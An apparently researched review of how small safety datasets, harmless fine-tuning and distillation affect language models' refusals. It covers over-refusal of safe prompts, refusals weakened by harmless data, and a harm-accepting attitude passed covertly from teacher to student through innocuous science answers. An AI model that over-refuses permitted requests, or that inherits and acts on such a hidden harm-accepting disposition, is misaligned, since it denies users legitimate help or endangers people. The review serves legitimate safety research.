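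The researchers measured harm in two ways. The first used a small language model trained on people's ratings of red-team conversations, which ranged from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). The second used OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores each answer between 0 and 1 in 11 categories, and they took the highest score. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them.

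After training on Alpaca alone, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding only 100 safety examples began to reduce harm, and harm fell further as more were added. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that 500 to 1,000 examples are enough to reduce harm substantially. With 500, the average harmfulness rating on the malicious instructions was 1.22 out of 4. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B followed a similar pattern.

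The 3% in the paper's abstract doesn't match any of the six amounts of safety examples. In the combined data, 500 examples make up 2.4% and 1,000 make up 4.8%, so 3% looks like a round number for the lower end of the range that the paper presents as sufficient.

The extra safety examples did not visibly reduce general ability. The table shows LLaMA 7B's scores on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The last column shows how often ChatGPT preferred the student's answer to one by text-davinci-003 on 300 general instructions.

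| Safety examples added | Share of training data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5% |
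| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0% |

Adding safety examples also caused over-refusal, which these tests would hardly detect because few of their questions resemble harmful ones. The student with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, which include a question about killing weeds, as dangerous. In the blind comparison on XSTest, the researchers often preferred the student without safety data. They suspect that the training set lacked safe prompts that look unsafe, so the student didn't learn when not to refuse.

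The two automatic measures have flaws. The rating model was trained only on red-team conversations, and it also gave high harm ratings to answers to ordinary instructions. Bianchi and colleagues trained another version with 2,000 helpful examples, which fixed this problem and showed the same decline in harm. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's classifier may be biased when it scores students trained on OpenAI's answers. The blind comparison provides a check on both measures, and it also found the safety-tuned students safer.

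A larger gap is that the experiment starts from LLaMA trained on Alpaca, not LLaMA itself. In *base llms refuse too*, plain LLaMA 7B refused about half of a set of harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, at most 12% of its answers to the malicious instructions were safe. The requests and the scoring differ, so the two numbers are only weak evidence of a drop. If the drop is real, harmless training data removed refusals that LLaMA already had, and some of the benefit of the safety examples came from restoring them.

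Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model trained on part of Open Assistant, in which about 0.5% of prompts are flagged. It gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50, compared with 44 for the Alpaca student. This would fit the idea that a modest number of harmful prompts in ordinary data is enough to help. However, the difference may also come from Guanaco's prompt, which described a polite assistant. Such a description was enough to make Pythia 12B refuse. Guanaco still offered suggestions for planning a terrorist attack.

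### Does the student need the harmful prompts?

The added examples contained both harmful prompts and refusals, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the students had been missing. A side result suggests it was the refusals. Even the student trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it wrote in support of such claims when instructed to. Evidently, it could identify the claims as objectionable but had not learned to refuse.

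*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) introduced Response Tuning, which trains a base model on answers without their prompts. Each training example begins with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model learns to produce the text after it. At test time, the model receives a prompt as usual. Students trained this way on Alpaca's answers replied acceptably to between 87% and 97% of ordinary instructions, depending on the base model, so they had largely learned from pretraining how an answer relates to a question.

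To test refusals, An and colleagues mixed 1,000 answers from Alpaca with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, choosing refusals that explain which rule the request would break. For comparison, they trained other students on the same answers together with their prompts. They repeated this with general answers from Dolly and from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples. The table shows the Alpaca results, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

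| Base model | With prompts: 0 refusals | 100 | 500 | Answers only: 0 refusals | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 86% | 92% | 42% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 82% | 91% | 39% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20% | 85% | 89% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19% | 79% | 90% | 21% | 25% | 45% |

The results for Gemma 2 9B fit the idea that the data mainly lacks refusals. When trained on 500 refusals without their prompts, it refused almost as often as the student trained with the prompts. The gap was much larger for the other three models. Across all twelve combinations of base model and general answers, 500 refusals without prompts raised the average refusal rate from 29% to 61%. With prompts, 100 refusals raised it from 25% to 78%, and 500 raised it to 85%. Refusals alone therefore produced about half of the improvement at 500 examples and a third at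 100, and 100 refusals with their prompts raised the rate more than 500 without them.

Even that may overstate what students can learn without prompts, because an explained refusal reveals much of the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal of the burglary request, for instance, mentions breaking into someone's house. The experiment removes the wording of the harmful prompts but leaves their topics in the training data, paired with refusals. A fairer test of whether topics matter would use apologies that give no reason, or refusals about only one topic.

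The scoring also favours the students slightly. An and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to sort answers into refusals and attempts to help, and it was right on 98% of 120 test cases. But they counted any answer without the requested information as a refusal, even a confused one. This may be why some students trained without any refusals appear to refuse quite often.

An and colleagues report a similar result without any training. They gave base models a few sample answers, one of them a refusal, and the models handled unsafe requests about as well as they did when the samples also included the users' prompts. But the text above the samples included an instruction not to write anything harmful, so the single refusal may have contributed little.

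The wording of the prompts also appears to matter. Bianchi and colleagues trained some students on red-team questions and others on the same questions reworded as instructions. The students trained on questions complied more often with malicious instructions, although the two sets covered the same subjects. A student that refuses to answer "How do I break into a house?" may still comply with a request for a written guide, and jailbreaks should be much harder for it to refuse.

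A student model also copies the kind of refusal in its training data. MPT-7B-chat was trained on a mixture that included Anthropic's conversations about harmful topics, in which the assistant sometimes dodges a request without refusing it. Its average harm rating on the malicious instructions was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA with 500 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7B-chat often replied that it didn't understand the question, as the assistant does in its training data. Harmful prompts with vague answers still count as coverage, but they seem to teach the student less than clear refusals do.

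### Larger models, later models and jailbreaks

The 3% result comes from 2023 and covers only direct requests to models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. An and colleagues effectively repeated the experiment on base models from 2024 when they trained students with prompts, using the same safety data, and the result held up well. All four models refused at least 79% of harmful requests after 100 examples. But 100 examples among 1,000 ordinary ones are 9% of the data, compared with 0.5% in the original experiment, and An and colleagues went through the data ten times instead of four. Neither study separates the number of safety examples from their share of the data, so we can't tell from either how much ShareGPT's 530 flagged prompts might help among 330,000 turns.

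The newer models also began to over-refuse with fewer safety examples. With Alpaca as the general data, the share of safe XSTest prompts they refused rose from 5–9% to 19–24% after 100 safety examples, and to 24–34% after 500. With LIMA, the share was at most 16% after 500. The models trained with LIMA also refused fewer harmful requests (69–80%), so the general data affects how readily a model refuses.

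After 500 examples, the Alpaca students trained with prompts refused 94% to 99% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions. They refused only 71% to 78% of those in HarmBench, where some requests come with a passage of background text, so about a quarter of HarmBench's harmful requests still worked without any jailbreak.

Later researchers have made small safety sets a standard part of training data. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses 1,800 Alpaca instructions and 200 harmful ones, citing Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that a small amount of safety data has a large effect. To reduce false refusals, its method has the model reason about safety before it answers. The 200 harmful prompts, though few, were carefully selected to cover every category of inappropriate content.

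*Every Sample Counts* (2026) is less encouraging about small or narrow safety sets. The researchers trained a Llama model on 1,000 long Alpaca examples to make it more helpful, subject to a safety constraint. In early trials with prompts from a safety dataset of about 30,000 examples, the safe behaviour did not generalise. They switched to BeaverTails, which has 330,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. This doesn't contradict the 3% result, because the training method differs from ordinary fine-tuning, but it suggests that the choice of harmful prompts can matter even when there are many.

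A few hundred safety examples can apparently teach a model to refuse harmful requests better than some developers' own training does. Kim and Kim found that Mistral's instruct model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. An and colleagues trained a student from the corresponding base model, and it refused 85% of harmful requests after 100 safety examples. The two studies used different requests, but the gap is large.

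*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examines why so few safety examples have such a large effect. It argues that a typical refusal depends on little in the prompt beyond a rough signal of harm, and that the model then produces nearly the same apology every time. In the paper's measurements, a model's answers to harmful instructions resemble one another much more than its answers to normal instructions do. A single stock response should be easier to learn than the many different answers that ordinary questions need.

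The same account would explain the over-refusal, since a student that reacts to a rough signal of harm will also react to "kill" in a question about weeds. It also predicts a weakness to jailbreaks, because a request written as lines in a play may not set off the signal. Bianchi and colleagues left adversarial prompts out because direct requests are more common, and they expected skilled attackers to get past their students' refusals. An and colleagues did not test jailbreaks either. Their students and the safety data are easy to reproduce, so testing the prediction with a standard set of jailbreaks would take little work.

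## Two experiments with no harmful prompts at all: a medical model and the Dolly dataset

ShareGPT has a few hundred harmful prompts and Alpaca has about five. Two later studies trained students on data with practically none and then tested them with harmful requests. If the only problem were that students don't learn refusals they never see, this training should leave them about as safe as their starting models. In both studies, students usually became less safe.

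### A medical student of an unsafe teacher

Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B, a general model from Meta, on 25,000 randomly chosen answers. They trained only a small set of added weights, which took 16 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $12 by their estimate.

They then wrote 50 harmful prompts in ten categories, including self-harm, unproven treatments and biological weapons. One was a question about how to fake a heart attack to get into hospital. Meta's LLaMA Guard classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The last column of the table shows the results of a second test, which used 5,000 model-written prompts.

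| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 | Share | Rough 95% interval | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 43 | 86% | 74–93% | 65% |
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 33 | 66% | 52–78% | 49% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 23 | 46% | 33–60% | 48% |

The intervals for the student and the teacher overlap slightly, but both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison is more informative. Their labels differed on ten prompts, and the student's total of unsafe answers was ten higher, so the student gave the unsafe answer on all ten. The student differed from its starting model on 22 prompts and gave the unsafe answer on 21 of them. A split of ten to nothing would happen by chance about once in 500 tries, and a split of 21 to one far less often.

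The student was also the least safe on the 5,000 prompts, though many of those reword the same requests. The near-tie between the other two models is doubtful, because the starting model's unsafe answers, listed by type of harm in the paper's appendix, add up to 2,162, which is too few for the reported 48%.

By those counts, the largest increase was in "specialised advice", with 1,685 answers from the student and 930 from the starting model. This category includes medical advice, so a model trained to answer medical questions directly is likely to have more answers counted in it. Unsafe answers also rose outside this category, with those about suicide and self-harm increasing from 270 to 403.

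### Whether the medical student had any refusals to inherit or lose

Jahan and Sun describe Meditron-7B as safety-aligned and conclude that the student acquired its medical skill but not its safety. But Meditron gave unsafe answers to 66% of the prompts. A student that copied it perfectly would have gone from 46% to 66% unsafe answers, which is half of the observed rise.

Meditron probably had no safety training to pass on. EPFL, the Swiss university that built it, continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on medical papers and clinical guidelines. *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* describes the result as a foundation model without instruction tuning and warns that it is not yet adapted to deliver its knowledge safely. Jahan and Sun may have used a version that someone had tuned further, but they call it only Meditron-7B.

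They also report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the harmful prompts, or seven, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% unsafe rate. At least 26 of its 33 unsafe replies must not have counted as substantive answers. Perhaps Meditron repeated or continued the harmful prompts, as base models often do, and the classifier flagged that text. Whatever the reason, Meditron's true rate of unsafe replies is less certain than the interval suggests.

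The student's starting model also seems to have been a base model. Jahan and Sun call it "the LLaMA-3 8B base model" and never mention the Instruct version. Meta uses the name without a suffix for the pretrained model, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* follows that convention. The model gave substantive answers to 78% of the harmful prompts, which would be surprising for an assistant with Meta's safety training. Some doubt remains because the researchers used a model they call Meta-LLaMA-3-8B to judge whether prompts were harmful, and an instruct model would be the natural choice for that.

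If this is right, the student had no trained refusals to lose, only any refusals it had picked up in pretraining. Lost refusals explain at most about half of the change. The starting model declined 11 of the 50 prompts, and the student gave new unsafe answers to 21, so the starting model had answered at least ten of those 21 safely. The student's answers to these prompts were more dangerous, perhaps because it had learned to be direct and specific about medicine.

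The researchers also trained students on smaller amounts of data. With 1,000 answers to questions about research abstracts, the student gave unsafe answers to 34 of the 50 prompts. The count was 38 with 5,000 answers from the mixed collection and 43 with 10,000. None of these sets contained harmful prompts, so the lack of them cannot explain why the count grew with the amount of harmless data. A difference of four or five prompts could be due to chance, and the smallest set also covered a different kind of question. Still, training on 1,000 harmless answers produced more than half of the total rise in unsafe answers.

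It isn't clear that using Meditron as the teacher mattered, because neither of two similarity measures suggests that the student copied it closely. The researchers compared the models' answers to 1,000 new medical questions using BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in meaning. The student scored 0.42 against Meditron, while the untrained model scored 0.50. The second measure rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35.

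Jahan and Sun did not train a student on harmless medical answers from another source as a control, which would have shown how much of the damage came from Meditron. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that random controls often match or exceed the gains in accuracy that researchers credit to distillation. Similarly, a student of an unrelated teacher might lose as much safety as Meditron's student did.

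### Distilling three safety-trained models on Dolly

Budathoki and colleagues started from models that certainly had safety training. Each student was a small instruct model, and its teacher was a larger one from the same family. The pairs were LLaMA 3B and 8B, Gemma 2B and 9B, and Qwen 3B and 7B.

The training prompts came from Dolly, the human-written dataset in which OpenAI's classifier flagged no prompts. The researchers trained on 11,435 of its 15,000 examples and went through them eight times.

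They had access to the teacher's probabilities for each next word, so they could combine two training objectives:

loss = ½ · [−log p_student(y|x)] + ½ · [divergence of the student from the teacher on x]

The first half is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with Dolly's answer as y. The second half is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed for each next word.

One Dolly prompt asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Suppose the next word in Dolly's answer is "tambourine". The teacher gives it a probability of 0.7 and the student 0.5, and both put the rest on "drum". The first half of the loss uses −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The second half uses the divergence, which is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. The loss for this word is the average of the two, about 0.39.

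The researchers trained each student in two formats. In the chat format, special markers show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end, as they did in the model's original training as an assistant. The non-chat format is plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". In the main tests, every student received prompts in the chat format, because that is how people normally use these models.

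The table shows attack success rates on four sets of harmful prompts. Two are new here: 200 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, and SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

| Student | Distillation format | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | before distillation | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA 3B | non-chat | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
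| LLaMA 3B | chat | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B | before distillation | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2B | non-chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2B | chat | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3B | before distillation | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 3B | non-chat | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 3B | chat | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on every test, but the amount varied widely. Gemma's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench more than tripled. On AdvBench, whose requests are blunt, no student answered more than 6% harmfully, so a study that used only AdvBench would have missed most of the decline in safety.

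LLaMA's HarmBench figures may be unusually high. When the researchers changed how the loss measures divergence, the chat student scored about 26% instead of 39.8%, and the non-chat student about 12.5% instead of 29.8%. At those rates, the non-chat student would be about where it started, but the chat student would still be at more than twice its original rate.

### The same damage without a teacher

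Budathoki and colleagues also trained the same three models on Dolly's answers without a teacher. Some of these results seem to mix fractions with percentages (LLaMA's rate on AdvBench is given as 0.04), but the chat-format results for SORRY-Bench look sound. There, LLaMA scored 28.7% without a teacher and 30.9% when distilled from one, Gemma scored 53.2% and 51.4%, and Qwen scored 41.7% and 41.0%, so the teacher made almost no difference.

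On HarmBench the comparison is less even. LLaMA scored 22.5% without a teacher. With one, it scored 39.8%, or about 26% under the other versions of the loss. Qwen was slightly worse without a teacher, and Gemma was worse with one.

The teachers may also have been less safe than they appear. The paper describes them as fine-tuned in a table caption, and the usefulness scores support this. The LLaMA teacher is listed at 30.4, close to the 30.3 that the 8B LLaMA model scored after training on Dolly in the chat format. Before any training on Dolly, that model scored 20.2. The same kind of training raised the 9B Gemma model's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%.

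If that version taught the Gemma student, adding harmful prompts to the data might not have helped much, since the teacher would have answered nearly half of them.

### How much the prompt format matters

The chat and non-chat students were trained on the same instructions, which included no harmful prompts. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was still 51% after one kind of training and 19% after the other, so the lack of harmful prompts cannot explain the difference.

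Budathoki and colleagues gave the student and the teacher different formats and concluded that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. The table shows the change in each attack success rate from its starting level, in percentage points.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | LLaMA, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-chat | non-chat | +0.6 | +17.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
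| non-chat | chat | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| chat | non-chat | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| chat | chat | +4.1 | +27.6 | +35.3 | +8.0 |

These numbers do not support the conclusion very well. When only the student used the chat format, no rate rose by more than 2.3 points. Apart from the doubtful +17.6 for LLaMA, the large rises happened only when both models used the chat format. The paper acknowledges this pattern by calling matched chat formats the primary source of the damage, which is a different claim from the conclusion.

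Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench after chat-format training without a teacher, but only 18.3% with a teacher that read plain text, even though half of the loss still trained it on the same answers in the same chat format. The mismatched teacher may have kept Gemma close to its original behaviour, or the format mismatch may have stopped it from learning much from Dolly. Usefulness scores would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison does not include them.

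Non-chat training looks safer partly because the main tests used the chat format. When the researchers also tested in plain text, the Gemma student trained without the chat format had a SORRY-Bench rate of 41.0%, compared with 19.9% for its starting model. LLaMA's rate rose from 35.2% to 50.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Harmless training in plain text had also weakened these models' refusals, but the damage showed mainly when they were tested in plain text.

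They had also gained less from the training. In the chat format, Gemma's usefulness score rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 after non-chat distillation, but to 30.2 after chat distillation. So training in plain text and deploying in the chat format, which Budathoki and colleagues cautiously recommend, loses most of the benefit of the training.

### Missing refusals or weakened refusals

The students may have had no chance to learn refusals because they never saw their teachers refuse anything, or the harmless training may have weakened refusals they already had. Both can be true, but only the second explains why a student would become less safe than its starting model. Traits can also pass from teacher to student through harmless answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because the students that trained on Dolly without a teacher also lost refusals.

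Measurements inside the models also suggest that refusal weakened. Budathoki and colleagues compared the direction of the internal signal that controls refusal before and after distillation, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. Gemma scored 0.99 after non-chat distillation and 0.53 after chat distillation. In the chat student, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also fell by half. When they added the original signal to the non-chat students, all three answered fewer harmful prompts, though this test used only 40 prompts.

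The same weakening happens in ordinary fine-tuning. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues with the discovery. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older instruct model from Meta, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.18 to 1.61 after training on all of Dolly and to 1.38 after training on all of Alpaca. It barely changed after training on 100 randomly chosen examples from either dataset. The changes are small and the margins of error wide, but the results suggest again that the amount of harmless data matters.

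The most useful evidence comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They also used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 99.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests safely before training and 81.7% after training on 2,000 examples from Dolly. They then had the original model rewrite Dolly's answers in its own words. A fresh copy trained on these rewrites answered 96.4% of the requests safely.

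Both copies trained on prompts from Dolly and saw no refusals, so the answers, rather than missing refusals, must explain the difference between them. Results were similar for Alpaca (86.5% with the original answers and 96.2% with the rewritten ones) and LIMA (81.4% and 94.4%). Yang and colleagues argue that answers unlike the model's own require larger changes to its weights, which disturb its other behaviour. A teacher's answers usually differ from the student's, so imitation should carry this risk even if the teacher is safe.

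The researchers identified safe answers by looking for refusal phrases, which a model that trains on its own wording may keep more often. That could exaggerate the difference in this comparison, although it seems unlikely to account for all of it.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* shows that models also lose their refusals when the source of those refusals is known. The researchers first trained base models to refuse and then trained them further on harmless data. Mistral 7B, trained to give short stock refusals, answered 24% of AdvBench's requests harmfully before the harmless training and 87% after it. A version trained to explain what was wrong with each request went from 11% to 70%. Refusals from such brief safety training may be more fragile than those in a commercial instruct model.

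The paper's explanation is that stock refusals are as easy to overwrite as to learn. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the weights, and further training may pull a model back towards what it learned in its much longer pretraining. If safety training mainly affects the first few words, thousands of examples that open with a helpful answer would be enough to weaken it.

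However, training on harmless data does not always weaken refusals. As a control, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained two Llama instruct models and one from Qwen on ordinary Alpaca examples. All three remained about as safe as before. Their average harm scores on AdvBench were between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. These models are newer than Llama-2-7B-Chat and were trained on about 1,000 examples, far fewer than the Dolly students.

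*Alpaca*'s answers also came from a model, so they may be closer than Dolly's to what an instruct model would write. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

The outcome also varies a lot between training runs. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B. On average they had become riskier in many categories, but the spread between versions was often larger than the average change. Given that much variation, three students trained on Dolly and one trained on medical questions are a small sample.

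Weakened refusals better explain the results for the students trained on Dolly, since training without a teacher did nearly the same damage on SORRY-Bench. The medical experiment does not show which explanation is right, because neither its teacher nor its starting model seems to have had safety training.

A better experiment would start from one instruct model and a fixed set of harmless prompts. One copy would train on a safe teacher's answers, another on human answers, and a third on the model's own answers. If only the third kept its refusals, unfamiliar answers would be the cause. If the copy trained on the teacher's answers did much worse than the one trained on human answers, something specific to the teacher would be involved.

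The researchers could test whether students also need the teacher's refusals by adding a few hundred harmful prompts to the data. One copy of the student would train on the teacher's refusals of those prompts, and another on refusals the student itself gave before training. If both recovered equally well, the data had lacked only examples of how the student already refused. The LLaMA pair would suit this test because the two models differed in safety before any training on Dolly. The 8B model answered 13.3% of SORRY-Bench's requests harmfully and the 3B model 26.7%, so a student that learned its teacher's refusals could end up clearly safer than it began.

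## An experiment in which harmless questions passed on a teacher's attitude to harm

The Dolly students lost refusals whether or not they had a teacher. To see what a teacher adds, researchers need teachers that answer equally well and differ only in how they treat harm. Tang and Yen built such teachers and trained students on the teachers' correct answers to science questions. The students came to differ in the same way as their teachers.

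### Teachers that differed in one attitude

The main teacher was Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. The researchers used 22 unfinished sentences about workplace dilemmas, such as "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". They trained one copy of the model to continue with "hold the change until the injury risk is removed" and another with "treat two percent as low enough to proceed". During training they pushed each copy's internal state towards the opposite ending, so it had to overcome that push to learn the intended one. They made the same two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, from the French company Mistral.

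They measured the result with *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a test that puts the model in charge of a business, such as a farm, and offers two options. One meets the business's target but injures some workers, and the other protects them but misses the target. Harm avoidance is the share of these dilemmas in which the model chooses the safe option. Because a model could score well by avoiding damage of any kind, a second set of dilemmas puts only cheap, replaceable objects at risk, so the sensible choice is to accept the damage. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people in 96% of cases but accepted damage to objects in only 13%.

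The unmodified Qwen teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of the dilemmas, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Their scores in science and in following instructions barely differed.

The teachers then answered 16,364 science questions. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. All the students of the Qwen teachers therefore saw the same questions, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

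### How far the students followed

The students were three instruct models: Qwen2.5-7B (an older Alibaba model), Ministral-8B (from Mistral) and Granite-4.1-8B (from IBM). The table shows their harm avoidance.

| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
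| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |

The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen teachers were 31 points apart, and their students ended up 15 to 28 points apart. In one dilemma, a delivery company could halve its delivery times by using faster routes that carried a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but one chose the faster routes because competitors already used them, while the other refused to put profit above public safety.

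The gaps in the table somewhat overstate the effect, because they were smaller when the researchers repeated the training twice with different random seeds. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B was 27.7 points in the table but 18.7 and 23.2 in the repeat runs. For Granite, it was 23.5 points in the table but 18.6 and 16.7 in the repeat runs. The averages over all three runs are still large, at 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Granite.

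Part of the difference comes from general caution. Granite accepted damage to objects in 93% of cases after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and in 82% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's.

The unmodified Qwen teacher also raised harm avoidance in all three students, so a teacher may not need special training to pass on its attitude. However, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 35.3% to 26.6% with the unmodified Mistral teacher, even though that teacher scored 36.8%. Training on science answers evidently shifts the score for other reasons too, so comparing the effects of differently trained teachers is more reliable than comparing a student with its starting model.

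The Mistral results are much weaker. Those two teachers were 27 points apart, but their students differed by only 14, 6 and 0.3 points. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Sharing a developer with the teachers does not explain it, since Ministral followed the Mistral teachers less closely than Qwen2.5-7B did.

### Divergence tokens

The science answers must have differed in some way between the teachers. To find the difference, the researchers gave both Qwen teachers the same answer up to the same point and compared their most likely next words. A divergence token is a position where the word in the answer is the most likely one for the teacher that wrote it but not for the other teacher. For instance, where an answer says that heat "spread" through a metal, the other teacher's most likely word might have been "moved".

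About 2% of positions were divergence tokens. The most frequent ones were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, with no terms about harm or safety, so someone who read the data for signs of a dangerous attitude would find nothing to remove. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

The researchers then trained new students without counting the loss at these positions. For comparison, they trained others with the same number of random positions left out.

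| Student | Gap with all positions | Gap without random positions | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

Granite's gap fell well below the smallest gap in its repeated runs, so divergence tokens probably accounted for much of the effect in that model. The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B is weaker, because one of its repeated runs had a gap of 18.7 points with nothing left out.

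According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that when models passed on preferences, training on divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer and leaving them out weakened it. With the science answers, a substantial gap remained in both students. The rest of the signal may lie in places where both teachers preferred the same word, but one more strongly.

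Paraphrasing did not remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three original student models rewrite the Qwen teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often.

### Training without the teacher's text, and attempts at repair

The attitude also passed through on-policy distillation, in which the teachers only scored the students' own answers. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of dilemmas when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers and in 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. Granite's figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are less than half the average gaps from training on written answers, but the researchers used a learning rate ten times lower and did not tune it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports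 the opposite for other kinds of bad behaviour, which transferred more strongly through on-policy distillation than through supervised fine-tuning.

Tang and Yen tested whether later safety training would undo the effect by applying supervised fine-tuning to students of the unmodified and the harm-accepting Qwen teachers, using 5,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The training made the students much worse. Harm avoidance fell to between 3% and 8%, and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose to at least 60%.

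Direct preference optimisation worked better. It trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. One version used 5,000 pairs from the same safety dataset, and another used 5,000 pairs about workplace dilemmas.

| Student and teacher | Measure | Before repair | Safety pairs | Dilemma pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | harm avoidance | 45.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
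| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | harm avoidance | 31.0% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite, unmodified | harm avoidance | 44.7% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite, harm-accepting | harm avoidance | 28.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | HarmBench attack success | 21.0% | 7.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | HarmBench attack success | 20.5% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Granite, unmodified | HarmBench attack success | 9.0% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
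| Granite, harm-accepting | HarmBench attack success | 7.0% | 0.5% | 6.0% |

The harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the others after either treatment. But that teacher's repaired Granite student avoided harm far more often than the unmodified teacher's unrepaired student, so developers can more than offset a bad teacher's effect even if some of its influence remains.

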